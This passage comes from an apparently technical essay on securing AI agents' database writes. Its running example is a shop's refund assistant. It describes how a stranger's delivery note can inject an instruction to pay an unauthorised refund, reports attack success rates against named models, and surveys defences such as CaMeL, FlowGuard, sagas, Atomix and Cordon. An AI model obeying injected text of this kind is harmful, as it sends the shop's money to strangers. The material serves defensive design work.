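The shop can remove some of the outsiders' text. For example, the order lookup could leave out delivery notes, since the assistant doesn't need them to say when a lampshade will arrive. But outsiders' text also arrives in places that developers may not think of as messages. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, a merchant puts an instruction into the description of a tea, and an agent that was only supposed to summarise products deletes a database table. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give examples with calendar entries and file names. And if the shop wants the assistant to use couriers' reports to assess damage, the model has to read text written by outsiders.

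#### How often do models obey it?

Current models resist most injected instructions, but the measured rate depends heavily on the attacker. OpenAI's internal test uses GPT-Red, which *GPT-Red* (2026) describes as an automated attacker trained through self-play. OpenAI also uses this approach to train its models to resist attacks. The security firm Gray Swan built a benchmark from public competition attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on that benchmark and on tests with a stronger attacker.

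| Model and test | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, internal test | Automated attacks from GPT-Red | The model resisted 99.79% of them. |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | A fixed set of 1,810 attacks, 15 attempts per scenario | At least one attempt succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases. |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan | A fixed set of 1,804 attacks, 15 attempts per scenario | At least one attempt succeeded in an estimated 1.0% of cases. |
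| Claude Fable 5.1, web browsing | Attacks developed against an older model, 10 attempts per scenario | 2.6% of attempts succeeded, in 10 of 110 scenarios. |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding | An attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios, 200 attempts per scenario | 57% of attempts succeeded, in 38 of 40 scenarios. |

The fixed sets represent an attacker who reuses known messages. In Gray Swan's tool-use scenarios, which resemble a refund assistant most closely, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.0% after 15 attempts. But these results can change when the set changes. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The September card reported 4.8% for the same model, after 670 attacks and nine scenarios had been added to the benchmark. The test conditions had also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can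 create a false sense of security.

In the coding test, the attacker can practise on the exact scenarios and try each one 200 times. Anthropic calls this deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the target system and risk detection with every attempt. The table also understates how well Fable 5.1 itself did, because an older model answers some requests after they trigger a safety classifier. All the successful attacks in the coding test went through that older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The attacker succeeded in 91% of attempts against Opus 5, including some that Opus 5 had answered itself.

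Safeguards around the model reduced these rates. In the coding test, probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them lowered the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13% of attempts, but attacks still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. In the browsing test, probes combined with a classifier that blocks dangerous calls stopped every attack.

A shop's attacker falls between these assumptions. The attacker cannot train on the shop's private prompt, but can buy something cheap, leave notes on that order and watch how the assistant reacts. Failed attempts cost almost nothing. If a note worked 0.1% of the times the assistant read it, an attacker who left notes on 1,000 orders could expect about one refund.

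The second condition has therefore become much weaker for the best models, but it still holds. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on the current kind of language model.

#### Does the assistant need so much authority?

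The shop can make the refund tool less useful to an attacker by giving it no field for a bank account and always refunding the original card. A stranger could still trigger a €70 refund but couldn't collect it.

The shop can also ask the owner to confirm. Ordinary code would show the amount and the account number on a page that the model can't change, and the tool would pay only after the owner clicks a button. This enforces R5 for order 812 if the owner reads the page. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. That is a bigger problem for a clerk who confirms hundreds of refunds a day than for a customer who confirms one. An agent that works overnight may also have nobody to ask.

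### Instructions that stay in the record

An injected instruction in a database can affect more than one run. The note on order 812 stays there until somebody deletes it, and the model reads it again whenever the assistant looks up the order. Since the model's output can vary, a note that fails at first may succeed on a later read. An attacker can also reach many agents with one text. In Anthropic's example, an email sent to a thousand inboxes attacks every agent that summarises one of those inboxes.

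The assistant can spread the instruction by copying it into other records. Suppose it reads the note, makes no refund, and saves a summary in the customer's file: "Remaining balance to be paid to the account on record." If a clerk deletes the note, the summary remains under the assistant's name, and the assistant may trust it more in a later run because it seems to come from inside the shop. *Always-On Agents* describes this loss of origin in memory systems that store a value without its sources.

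To prevent this, the record has to keep each text's origin when the text is copied. A summary of a stranger's note should still count as a stranger's text, however many times the assistant rewrites it.

### Why the stored values cannot reveal the violation

The order row is the same whether the €70 refund came from the owner's request or from an instruction in the note, so no added rule about amounts, dates or totals can distinguish the two refunds.

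R5 is a rule about what influenced the write. Let r be the owner's request, s the shop's own data and d the text by outsiders, and let the system's write be w = f(r, s, d), with the model's random draws held fixed. In its strictest form, R5 requires that

f(r, s, d) = f(r, s, d′) for all possible texts d and d′.

Replacing the stranger's note with any other note must not change the write. Security researchers call this condition noninterference. It compares two runs, so nobody can verify it from one final state. On order 812, the system writes nothing if the note is harmless and refunds €70 if the note contains the instruction, so the write depends on the note and the condition fails.

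The defences below restrict the paths through which d can reach the write, rather than comparing runs directly. The condition then holds by design for at least part of the write.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six patterns that achieve this to different degrees. The table applies them to the shop.

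| Pattern | How it works | What the shop gives up | What outside text can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. | Any action not on the list, and follow-up steps that depend on a result | Nothing through tool results, but a customer's message may still lead to a wrong choice. |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads any data. | Changes of plan after reading the data | The inputs to the planned calls, such as an amount |
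| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | Free comparison of the documents | The answer about the document that contains the text |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model uses the tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. | Plans that react to what the text says | The value that the quarantined model extracts |
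| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and sends untrusted text to other models. | Steps that the program did not anticipate | Values that the program passes on |
| Context-minimization | The software removes the customer's message once the model has chosen an action. | Replies that take the customer's exact wording into account | The first choice of action, and anything the results contain |

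With plan-then-execute, the owner's question about the lampshade produces a plan to look up the order and then write a reply. The plan has no refund call, so the note can't cause one. At worst, the note can make the reply wrong or misleading.

Suppose instead that the owner asks for a refund for the broken lamp. The plan then contains a refund call with an empty field for the amount, which the model fills in after reading the order. The stranger's note might change the amount from €30 to €70 or insert another account number, so that the refund differs from the one the owner requested.

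The dual LLM pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit to Simon Willison, hides even the extracted value from the privileged model, which does the planning. The quarantined model might extract an account number, which ordinary software stores under a name such as ACCOUNT. The privileged model can write "refund to ACCOUNT" but never receives the contents, so they cannot change its plan. The software inserts the real number when it makes the call, so if that number came from the stranger's note, the money still goes to the stranger.

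### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, addresses this weakness by tracking where each value came from. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), its interpreter, the software that runs the model's program, checks a security policy before each tool call. A refund for the lamp could work as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the owner's message and writes a program. The program looks up the order, has the quarantined model identify the broken item, finds its price and calls the refund tool.
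2. The interpreter runs the program and attaches a record of sources to every value. The price comes from the shop's price list, while the choice of item depends partly on the notes.
3. Before the refund call, the interpreter compares these sources with the policy. The shop might require that an account number come from the owner's message or the original payment.
4. If the number came from a note, the interpreter blocks the call.

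CaMeL uses the term "capabilities" for the permissions attached to values, which is also the term for Hardy's combination of a name with the permission to use it. A number from the note does not have permission to be used as a refund account, even though the assistant is allowed to make refunds.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends this design to systems with several agents. If one agent passes a database query result to a coordinator, the coordinator receives it as tool output, so CaMeL still treats it as untrusted.

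On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data agents use, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's performance on ordinary tasks as comparable to an undefended agent's. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Part of the loss comes from the design, because the planning model has to write its program without seeing the data. If order 812 contains two different lamps, a program that expected one will fail unless it includes a step for asking the owner. Policies can also block proper requests, for example when a customer really has left a new account number in a note.

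CaMeL trusts the user's request. In a shop, the user is a member of the public, so the policy also has to stop the owner's requests from breaking R1 or R3. The owner may also paste in text from an attacker's website without realising that it contains an instruction, which the privileged model would then read as part of the request.

### Tracking data flow inside the database

A database can also keep outsiders' text from reaching the model. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* proposes that databases enforce rules on data flow, just as they already enforce access rights, so that the rules apply to every agent that uses the database. Its policy language, FlowGuard, traces each result to the rows that produced it.

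If the database joins order row a with notes b₁ and b₂ and merges the results, FlowGuard describes the origin of the merged row as

a × b₁ + a × b₂,

where × means that the database joined two rows and + means that it combined alternatives. To guard against injection, every table gets a column called "sanitized". Rows written by users or agents start as false and become true only after a check, such as a person's approval or a test of the text's format. FlowGuard then drops every result to which an unsanitized row contributed.

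The stranger's note on order 812 is marked unsanitized, so a query that combines the order with its notes returns nothing. A query for the order alone still works. The mark covers whole rows, so the shop would have to keep notes in a separate table, or one unsanitized note would hide the entire order. The assistant's summary of the note would also start as unsanitized, which prevents the instruction from being returned in text attributed to the assistant.

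FlowGuard enforces its policies by rewriting the query before the database runs it, so the database software needs no changes. The overhead was close to zero for most standard benchmark queries, and at least ten times lower than that of systems that record all origins and filter afterwards. The test timed a policy that drops results with too few contributing rows, so it didn't measure the overhead of the injection policy.

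How much protection this gives depends on what counts as sanitizing. A format check can confirm that a field holds only a date or a number, but it cannot determine whether free text contains an instruction, so a person or a fallible classifier has to decide. FlowGuard also checks only one query at a time. The paper lists as an open problem unsanitized text that reaches a prompt through several queries, each harmless by itself. The database cannot track text that goes through email or another company's tool.

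### When outside text has to determine the write

Some writes are supposed to depend on information from outsiders. If the shop refunds damaged goods based on a courier's report, that report must be able to change the refund from €0 to €30. Both strict noninterference and a rule that hides all unsanitized text from the model would make the report useless.

The shop can still limit the report's effect on the refund. Suppose a quarantined model reads the report and may return only "damaged", "undamaged" or "unclear", while code looks up the price and refunds it to the original card. The worst outcome is then a €30 refund for an undamaged lamp, whatever the report contains. If the model returned an amount instead, an injected instruction could set the refund to any amount up to the €70 that R1 allows.

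Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar limit in an agent that looks for invoices. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. The author of a malicious file can get it classified as an invoice, but could achieve the same by submitting an actual invoice. Likewise, a courier gains nothing by planting an instruction in the damage report that he or she couldn't gain by lying about the damage.

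None of these designs can detect the lie. Provenance can show that the courier's report led to the refund, and a database can check that lineage again at commit, but somebody still has to decide which refunds a courier's report alone can justify. This decision is hardest for free text, which can't be checked against a short list of permitted values. If an assistant using plan-then-execute emails the day's schedule to a manager, a malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can change anything in the body of the email.

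## Transactions that hold effects back until they can be settled

To refund order 812, the assistant reads the order, works out the amount, enters the refund in the order table, instructs the payment provider and emails the customer. If the provider rejects the payment, neither the order table nor the email should show a refund of €30. A database transaction ensures that either all the changes inside one database take effect or none do, but an agent's task takes longer and includes actions outside the database, such as the payment and the email.

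### Why a database transaction cannot cover the whole task

Databases commonly protect transactions with locks. A lock reserves a record for one transaction and makes others wait until that transaction ends. This works well when transactions last milliseconds, but an agent may spend minutes on model calls between reading an order and changing it. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that agents also read widely, for example by searching a whole code repository, so they would lock far more than they change.

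Long transactions caused trouble well before language models. One problem is deadlock, in which transactions wait for each other's locks and none can continue. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) cites an analysis by Gray in which the frequency of deadlocks grew with the fourth power of the number of objects a transaction used, so using twice as many objects would cause 16 times as many deadlocks.

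Many of an agent's writes also have effects outside the database. If the shop rolls back its order table, the provider does not take back the €30. Lyu and colleagues give the example of an agent repairing a live cluster in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. The agent has to apply each change to see whether it worked, so it can't keep the changes in a private copy until the end.

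*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's state by who can observe it, whether software can revert it and whether software can reproduce it after a failure. Only the agent sees its own context, and a restarted agent can't reliably regenerate it. The orchestrator, the software that assigns work to the agents, can log and revert its own records. Everyone can see external state, such as a payment or an email. Software can keep control of an external effect by staging it, which means holding it back until the whole group it belongs to may commit. Once the effect is released, the only remedy is compensation, a later action that counteracts it.

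### Sagas and compensation

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, which they called a saga. Each short transaction commits immediately and releases its locks. For each step Tᵢ, the programmer also supplies a compensating transaction Cᵢ. The system guarantees that it will run either

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ or T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

Suppose T₁ adds €30 to the refunded total on order 812, T₂ pays the customer and T₃ sends the email. T₁ raises the total from €50 to €80, but the provider rejects the payment, so the system runs C₁. By the time C₁ runs, a clerk has refunded another €20 and the total is €100. C₁ has to subtract €30, which leaves €70. Restoring the old value of €50 would erase the clerk's refund. Garcia-Molina and Salem make the same point about an airline seat, where the compensation subtracts one reservation rather than restoring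 the earlier count.

Compensation rarely erases every effect of a transaction. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest compensating for a letter by sending a second one that explains the problem, and for a cheque by asking the bank to stop the payment. They note that a transaction that fires a missile may be impossible to undo. A bug can also make a compensation fail, leaving the system unable to finish the saga or undo it. For this case, they propose running an alternative version of the code or, less elegantly, having a programmer fix the code by hand. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends making compensation steps idempotent so that software can safely repeat them.

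In the original design, programmers write the compensations in advance and the system stores the code where a crash can't destroy it. Some agent systems leave this work to the model. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM, an agent system based on sagas, for relying on prompts to find the compensating operation for each tool. A model could charge the customer €30 to compensate for a refund that never went through. Only 27 of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* examined had any rollback mechanism.

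Sagas also give up isolation, because other transactions can see their partial results. Between T₁ and C₁, the order table shows €80 refunded. A second agent asked to refund €70 would find only €40 available and refuse, even though the €30 payment had failed. Garcia-Molina and Salem recommend storing such intermediate amounts openly in the database. In their example, a saga withdraws money from one account and later deposits it in another, and a record of funds in transit lets an auditor account for all the money between the two steps. The shop could likewise mark the €30 as pending, which would signal the second agent to wait.

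### Two agents on one order

Suppose the customer who placed order 812 complains about late delivery by chat and about bad packaging by email. Two agents handle the complaints at the same time, and each decides on a goodwill refund of €40.

1. Agent A reads that the shop has refunded €50.
2. Agent B reads the same €50.
3. Each agent calculates 50 + 40 = 90 ≤ 120 and calls the refund tool.
4. A policy-permissive tool pays both refunds.

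Each agent expects a total of €90, but the real total is 50 + 40 + 40 = €130, which breaks R1. If each agent also writes its own result into the running total, one write overwrites the other and the order row shows €90. Database engineers call this a lost update. *Position* (2026) classifies lost updates among agents as violations of both consistency and isolation.

Both agents reasoned soundly from what they had read. If they had worked one after the other, the second would have read €90 and found that adding €40 would bring the total to €130. Serializable isolation would prevent the failure, since no serial order of the two agents produces it.

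A self-enforcing refund tool could also prevent it by adding up the refunds and writing the new one in a single serializable database transaction. That works for R1 because the rule needs only a sum and a comparison. It doesn't work when the decision depends on how a model interprets several records, because the model has to read them before it calls the tool.

#### Failures without overlapping writes

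Lyu and colleagues show that giving each agent its own set of objects to change, as developers sometimes do, doesn't always prevent errors. On a live Kubernetes cluster, agent A had to find and repair every service that ran a faulty software image. Agent B had to create a canary, a test copy of one service that would later receive a small share of the traffic. A listed the services before the canary existed, and B copied the image before A repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image. The agents never wrote to the same object, so the error came entirely from the timing of their reads.

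Running tasks in a sensible order does not always prevent errors either. Mraz and colleagues had several agents remove an outdated feature from the web framework Django. One agent correctly waited for another to finish, then used an attribute that the other had just deleted. Running the tasks in parallel in the planned order took about 40% less time than running them one at a time, but the result was wrong. After the planner added the missing dependencies, the agents succeeded and were still 1.23 times as fast as when the tasks ran one at a time. These figures come from one task with a hand-written plan, averaged over five runs.

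#### Three ways to coordinate the agents

| Method | What happens on order 812 | Total refunded | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lock for each tool call | Both agents read €50 and release the lock. Then they pay in turn. | €130 | Almost no waiting, but no protection |
| A lock for the whole task | B cannot read the order until A has finished. It then reads €90. | €90 | B waits through all of A's model calls. |
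| Revalidation before commit | Both agents read €50. A commits, and the software rejects B's refund because the order has changed. | €90 | B has to start again. |

The row for the whole-task lock assumes that A has exclusive use of the order from the start. Classical two-phase locking lets several transactions read a record at once and requires exclusive use only for writing. Under that scheme, A and B would both hold a read lock on order 812 and each would wait for the other to release it before writing, so the database would have to abort one of them.

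Lyu and colleagues tested two-phase locking and revalidation on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same objects. Locking caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and the agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as if they had worked one at a time. Revalidation caused 0.95 aborts per trial, ran at 0.93 times the serial speed and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Without coordination, the agents were fast, but only 13% of trials passed. Both methods would add much less overhead for agents that rarely touch the same objects.

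In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) had four agents change the same retail orders. With a lock for each call, the agents committed 4.91 violations per run, about the same as the 4.97 without protection. A lock held for the whole task prevented every violation, but agents waited 112 milliseconds on average, and 45 milliseconds even when they worked on different orders. These waits are short because the experiment used brief pauses in place of the model's thinking time. Revalidation also prevented every violation. In tests with a real model, revalidation rejected three commits per run with four agents and seven with eight.

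*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) notes that the classical isolation levels do not directly address the long model call between a read and a write. Revalidation comes closest to doing so, since it lets both agents run their model calls at the same time. But it protects order 812 only if B's payment is still waiting when the check fails. If the provider has already paid, the shop learns about the conflict too late to stop the payment.

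### Atomix

Mohammadi and colleagues' system, Atomix, combines revalidation with staging. It runs a tool and settles the tool's effect in separate steps, so a tool call can return without its effect becoming final.

1. Atomix opens a transaction and numbers its work to fix its place in the order.
2. For each tool call, an adapter records which resources the call reads, in which version, and which it may change. An adapter is a short piece of code that a developer writes for each tool.
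3. The adapter runs the call or holds it back, depending on the type of effect.
4. When no call is still running, the orchestrator seals the transaction. The list of reads and effects, known as the footprint, is now final. Atomix aborts the transaction if a tool tries to add anything later.
5. Atomix waits until no earlier work on any resource in the footprint can still arrive.
6. It checks whether anyone has changed the data that the transaction read. If so, it aborts the transaction, and the agent tries again with current data.
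7. If all is well, Atomix commits and releases the calls it has held back. After an abort, it discards those calls and compensates for the ones that have already run, starting with the latest.

The fifth step uses a number called a frontier for each resource r. The orchestrator may raise frontier(r) to e only after every transaction on r with a number below e has committed or aborted. Let e(T) be the highest number among the reads and effects of transaction T. Then T may commit only if

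frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r in its footprint.

Suppose agent A's transaction has number 7, agent B's has number 8, and both have read version 3 of order 812. B finishes first. The frontier is still at 7 because A might change the order, so B waits. Then A commits, the provider pays €40, and the order moves to version 4. The orchestrator raises the frontier to 8, which is high enough for B, but the version B read is now outdated, so Atomix aborts B before B's payment request reaches the provider. On the second attempt, B reads €90, which leaves only €30. If A had aborted, the order would have stayed at version 3 and B's refund would have gone through.

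#### Three kinds of effect

| Effect | When the tool runs | What an abort does | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | At once | Runs a compensating action | Reserving a replacement lamp |
| Bufferable | At commit | Discards the staged change | Saving a summary in a local customer file |
| Irreversible | At commit | Cancels the waiting call | Paying €30 or emailing the customer |

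Each class has a drawback. A reversible effect is visible to outsiders before the commit, so another shop system might see the reserved lamp and order a new one from the supplier. For an irreversible effect, the agent receives only a notice that the call is queued, so it can't react to the provider's answer within the same transaction and shouldn't tell the customer that the money is on its way.

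A transaction may also contain several irreversible effects. Atomix releases them one at a time, so the provider might pay before the email server fails permanently. Atomix then records which effects happened and which did not. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that software above the tools can't avoid this, because the provider and the email server would both have to support a protocol for committing together.

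#### How well it worked

Mohammadi and colleagues built Atomix and the alternatives in one test program, so the table compares methods, not commercial products. Checkpoint replay restores a saved state of the workflow and runs it again. Try-confirm-cancel needs tools that can reserve an effect and then confirm or cancel it. The write-ahead log in the table records changes so that software can roll them back.

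| Method | Clean success with faults in 30% of tool calls | Invalid sends released, out of 500 | Clean runs in the combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 | 84% |
| Checkpoint replay | 53% | 200 | 63% |
| Revalidation | 7% | Not tested | 82% |
| Saga compensation | 7% | 400 | 68% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 3% | 0 | 79% |
| Locks with a write-ahead log | 3% | 0 | 70% |
| No protection | 0% | 500 | 67% |

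The fault test used 30 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. A run counted as clean if it completed the task and left no duplicates or unfinished compensations. Atomix succeeded in 17 of 30 tasks and checkpoint replay in 16, a statistical tie. They were also statistically tied, at 59% and 54%, in a larger set of 114 runs with fewer faults.

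The large gap between Atomix and the other methods depends on how the faults occur. To stress the systems, the researchers used independent faults at a rate of 30%. When faults came in bursts of three and affected about 12% of calls, Atomix cleanly completed 67% of the tasks, compared with 60% for the agent without protection. With only 30 tasks per method, this difference could be due to chance.

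In the test of irreversible effects, a workflow tried to send a message and then had to abort, for example because another tool failed or the workflow's data had become outdated. Atomix released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. Checkpoint replay released 200 invalid messages because it repeated calls that had already gone out. Sagas released 400 because a compensating action cannot unsend an email.

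Try-confirm-cancel and locks with a log matched Atomix here, but developers had to write about 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, respectively, compared with 17 for Atomix. In the combined test, which mixed faults, competing agents and irreversible confirmations, Atomix was statistically tied with revalidation, a whole-task lock and try-confirm-cancel. Atomix's advantage is therefore that it does well on every test with a single mechanism, without long waits or much code per tool.

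#### What Atomix has to trust

The guarantees rest on three assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail in the shop | What happened in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every call with an effect goes through an adapter. | A clerk pays a refund on the provider's website. | Atomix has no control over such calls. |
| Adapters describe each call correctly. | The refund adapter fails to list order 812 as a resource, or labels emails as reversible. | Adapters that listed too few resources led to 66 violations in 200 trials. A wrong effect class released 17 irreversible effects in 200. |
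| The orchestrator raises a frontier only after all earlier work has ended. | It raises the frontier to 8 while agent A is still deciding. | All 200 trials committed out of order. |

If an adapter lists too many resources, transactions wait unnecessarily, but this does no other harm. If the orchestrator never raises a frontier, the work stops. The prototype runs as a single process, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim that its guarantees would hold across several machines.

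### Cordon

Atomix by itself checks whether other work interferes with a transaction. Cordon, which Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cordon*, checks whether the steps of a whole task, taken together, obey a policy. It has three main parts:

- The shadow state holds the agent's changes to files and other local data. The agent sees its own changes, but nobody else does until the commit.
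- The outbox holds messages, payments and other external actions, along with their destination, their content and the authority behind them.
- The lineage graph records which results influenced later results, changes and actions.

In the paper's example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads log files that contain a secret key, summarises the failures and prepares a message to colleagues on Slack. Each step looks normal. The lineage graph contains the path

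log → summary → message,

so Cordon can stop the message even if the summary has reworded or encoded the secret. For the stranger's note on order 812, the path would lead from the note through the account number to the refund in the outbox. Cordon would block the payment if the shop's policy forbade account numbers from delivery notes. CaMeL would reach the same verdict before the refund call, while Cordon judges the task as a whole and can also discard the local changes made along the way.

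Chen and colleagues write the commit condition as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

T is the transaction, and Cₜ stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy at time t. E is the set of external actions, W is the set of local writes, and D is the set of local deletions. A transaction may commit only if it satisfies Cₜ, its external actions have not yet been sent, and Cordon can still undo its local changes.

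Like Wu and Gong's Sentinel, Cordon can catch violations that checking each call separately would miss. The Slack call alone shows a summary and a destination, but not whether the summary came from a secret. Cordon also has blind spots, such as plugins whose effects it can't observe.

Cordon also has to handle crashes during a commit. Before committing, it writes a list of all staged changes and actions. After a restart, it uses the list to complete the local changes if they still match and to roll them back if they don't. It doesn't resend an external action that may already have gone out unless there is evidence that the earlier attempt failed. If a crash interrupts a command, Cordon flags the command for human review.

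#### The test with 45 workflows

Chen and colleagues wrote 45 risky workflows, such as changing a sensitive setting through a harmless-looking command or uploading text derived from a secret. Without protection, the agent committed the forbidden effect in all 45. Adapters that imitated existing defences, including prompt guards, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 before the commit, detected another 5 only after the commit, and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit.

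The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so other attacks might be more successful. All 45 workflows were risky, so a system that blocked everything would also have scored 45 out of 45. The best evidence that Cordon doesn't block too much comes from ordinary tasks. On a subset of τ-bench, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and on a subset of Terminal-Bench it scored 100% both ways.

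Cordon's delays depended mostly on how it handled approvals. When a simulated reviewer approved every request, the average risky workflow took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. When the reviewer rejected them, it took 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped earlier. Undoing a failed step in the shadow state took about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 unwanted file changes, and the agent could not continue in any trial.

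### Agentic Transaction

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, use the ACID properties for a different purpose. They redefine consistency as "semantic consistency", meaning that the result satisfies the task, its constraints and the available evidence. Their system, ACID-Agent, analyses collections of data files in cycles of exploring the data, running code and validating the result. Only validated results reach the next cycle.

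The validation combines execution errors, a language model's reflection on the result, and a measure of confidence. For an output with tokens y₁ to yₙ and a context x, the confidence is

conf(y | x) = exp((1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)).

The confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a two-token output has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its confidence is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

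ACID-Agent compares the probability of important pieces of code with and without the evidence from exploration. Suppose an agent adds up a shop's refunds and has to decide whether to leave out cancelled ones. If a description of the data makes the code that leaves them out much more probable, the evidence apparently supports that choice. If the description makes little difference, ACID-Agent tries again, up to twice per cycle. Sun and colleagues set the threshold at a difference of 0.50 for code and 0.25 for decisions. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, calculates the probabilities because the larger models' providers don't reveal the probabilities from those models.

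The method improved results on KramaBench, a set of 104 data analysis tasks. When both systems used Qwen3.5, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code scored 64.0%. With GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%. The researchers ran one group of tasks three times. ACID-Agent scored 88.9% on this group, and its results on the same task typically varied by 18.6 points between runs. Claude Code scored 63.9%, with a typical variation of 30.9 points.

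#### Why this is not a database guarantee

A database guarantee, such as a foreign key that enforces R2, covers every execution that meets its assumptions, whereas a confidence check only makes errors less common. Suppose a share ε of the results is wrong, the check passes a share m of the wrong results, and it rejects a share f of the correct ones. Then the share of wrong results among those that pass is

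εm / (εm + (1 − ε)(1 − f)).

With ε = 5%, m = 20% and f = 10%, about 1.2% of the accepted results are wrong. That is much lower than 5%, but a shop that accepted 1,000 refunds would still make about 12 bad ones.

The rates can also change with the model, the task or the attacker. The confidence check measures whether evidence makes an output more probable, but an outsider may have written that evidence. For example, the stranger's note on order 812 could make a €70 refund look better supported.

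Databases never guaranteed the semantic consistency described in *Agentic Transaction* either. Haerder and Reuter left it to the programmer to write correct transactions, and a foreign key cannot be used to check whether an analysis answers the user's question, so there is good reason to use a model's judgement for such questions. But atomicity, isolation and durability in a database come from mechanisms that work the same way however good the program is, and the shared name can lead readers to expect the same of semantic consistency. Some parts of ACID-Agent are mechanical, such as keeping failed steps from changing the workspace and the agent's memory. When the researchers removed this protection, the score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3%.

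In CoAgent, a system proposed by Lyu and colleagues, software notifies an agent when another agent changes something it has read. The notified agent's model decides whether the change matters and which steps to redo. The software then undoes and reorders misplaced writes, using an inverse operation that each tool has registered in advance. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as serial execution, and its correctness stayed within 5% of that baseline. But its guarantee of serializability depends on the models judging the notifications correctly, and a cheap model misjudged their relevance in 5% of trials.

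### A wrong transaction commits as cleanly as a right one

An Atomix transaction, like a database transaction, can commit even when it is wrong. If the assistant decides to refund €80 on order 812 and no other work interferes, Atomix releases the payment even though the refund breaks R1.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this limit. Atomix committed all 22 transactions whose content was invalid. Developers can install a check that runs on the sealed transaction just before the commit, and with a suitable check Atomix committed none of the 22.

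Compensation doesn't solve the problem either, because something has to trigger it. A failed payment or an outdated read can trigger an abort, but the €80 refund produces no error. Staging at least holds the refund back while a check runs, and the check can cover the complete transaction instead of a single call. But the check can reject the refund only if somebody has written R1 into it.

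## Checking constraints before and after a write

R1 describes the order table after a refund, but a check that runs before the refund can use only the current table and the proposed call. To stop the €80 refund before it happens, a developer has to rewrite R1 as a rule about the call.

### Deriving a gate from an invariant

The computer scientist Tony Hoare published the standard method in 1969. The expression

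{P} S {Q}

means that if condition P holds before program S runs, and S finishes, then condition Q holds afterwards. P is called the precondition and Q the postcondition. If S assigns a new value to a variable, one finds P by writing that new value into Q.

In the shop, S adds an amount x to the refunded total, and Q is R1:

{refunded + x ≤ paid} refunded := refunded + x {refunded ≤ paid}.

For order 812 the precondition is 50 + x ≤ 120, so x ≤ 70. A gate that checks this allows refunds of €30 and €70 and rejects €80. It stops every refund that would break R1 and no others. R1 alone would also allow a refund of −€50, which would reset the total to zero and make the full €120 refundable again. The rule that the total never shrinks excludes this, so the complete gate is 0 < x ≤ 70.

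The derivation depends on an accurate description of S. Suppose the tool also returns €5 for postage with each refund. The total then rises by x + 5 and the correct limit is €65, but a gate based on the old description would allow a refund of €70, bringing the total to €125. The €50 figure must also still be correct when the tool writes. Otherwise, two agents working on the same order can both pass the gate using that figure and together break R1.

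### Where a check can run

| Place | What the check can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | Only the text of the call | It has no facts about the order. |
| Gate before the call | The call, the database and the login session | The data may change before the tool writes. |
| The tool's own precondition | The call and the tool's data | Another tool may write to the same table without the check. |
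| Database constraint | The stored rows | The database has no record of the conversation. |
| Validation of the resulting state | The actual new state | It comes too late for effects already released. |

Checking the result doesn't depend on a correct description of the tool, so it would catch the €5 for postage. Inside a database transaction, the software can insert the refund row, add up the refunds and roll back if the total exceeds the original payment. Wu and Gong's Sentinel does something similar on a temporary copy. The software has to wait until the check has finished before it sends the money.

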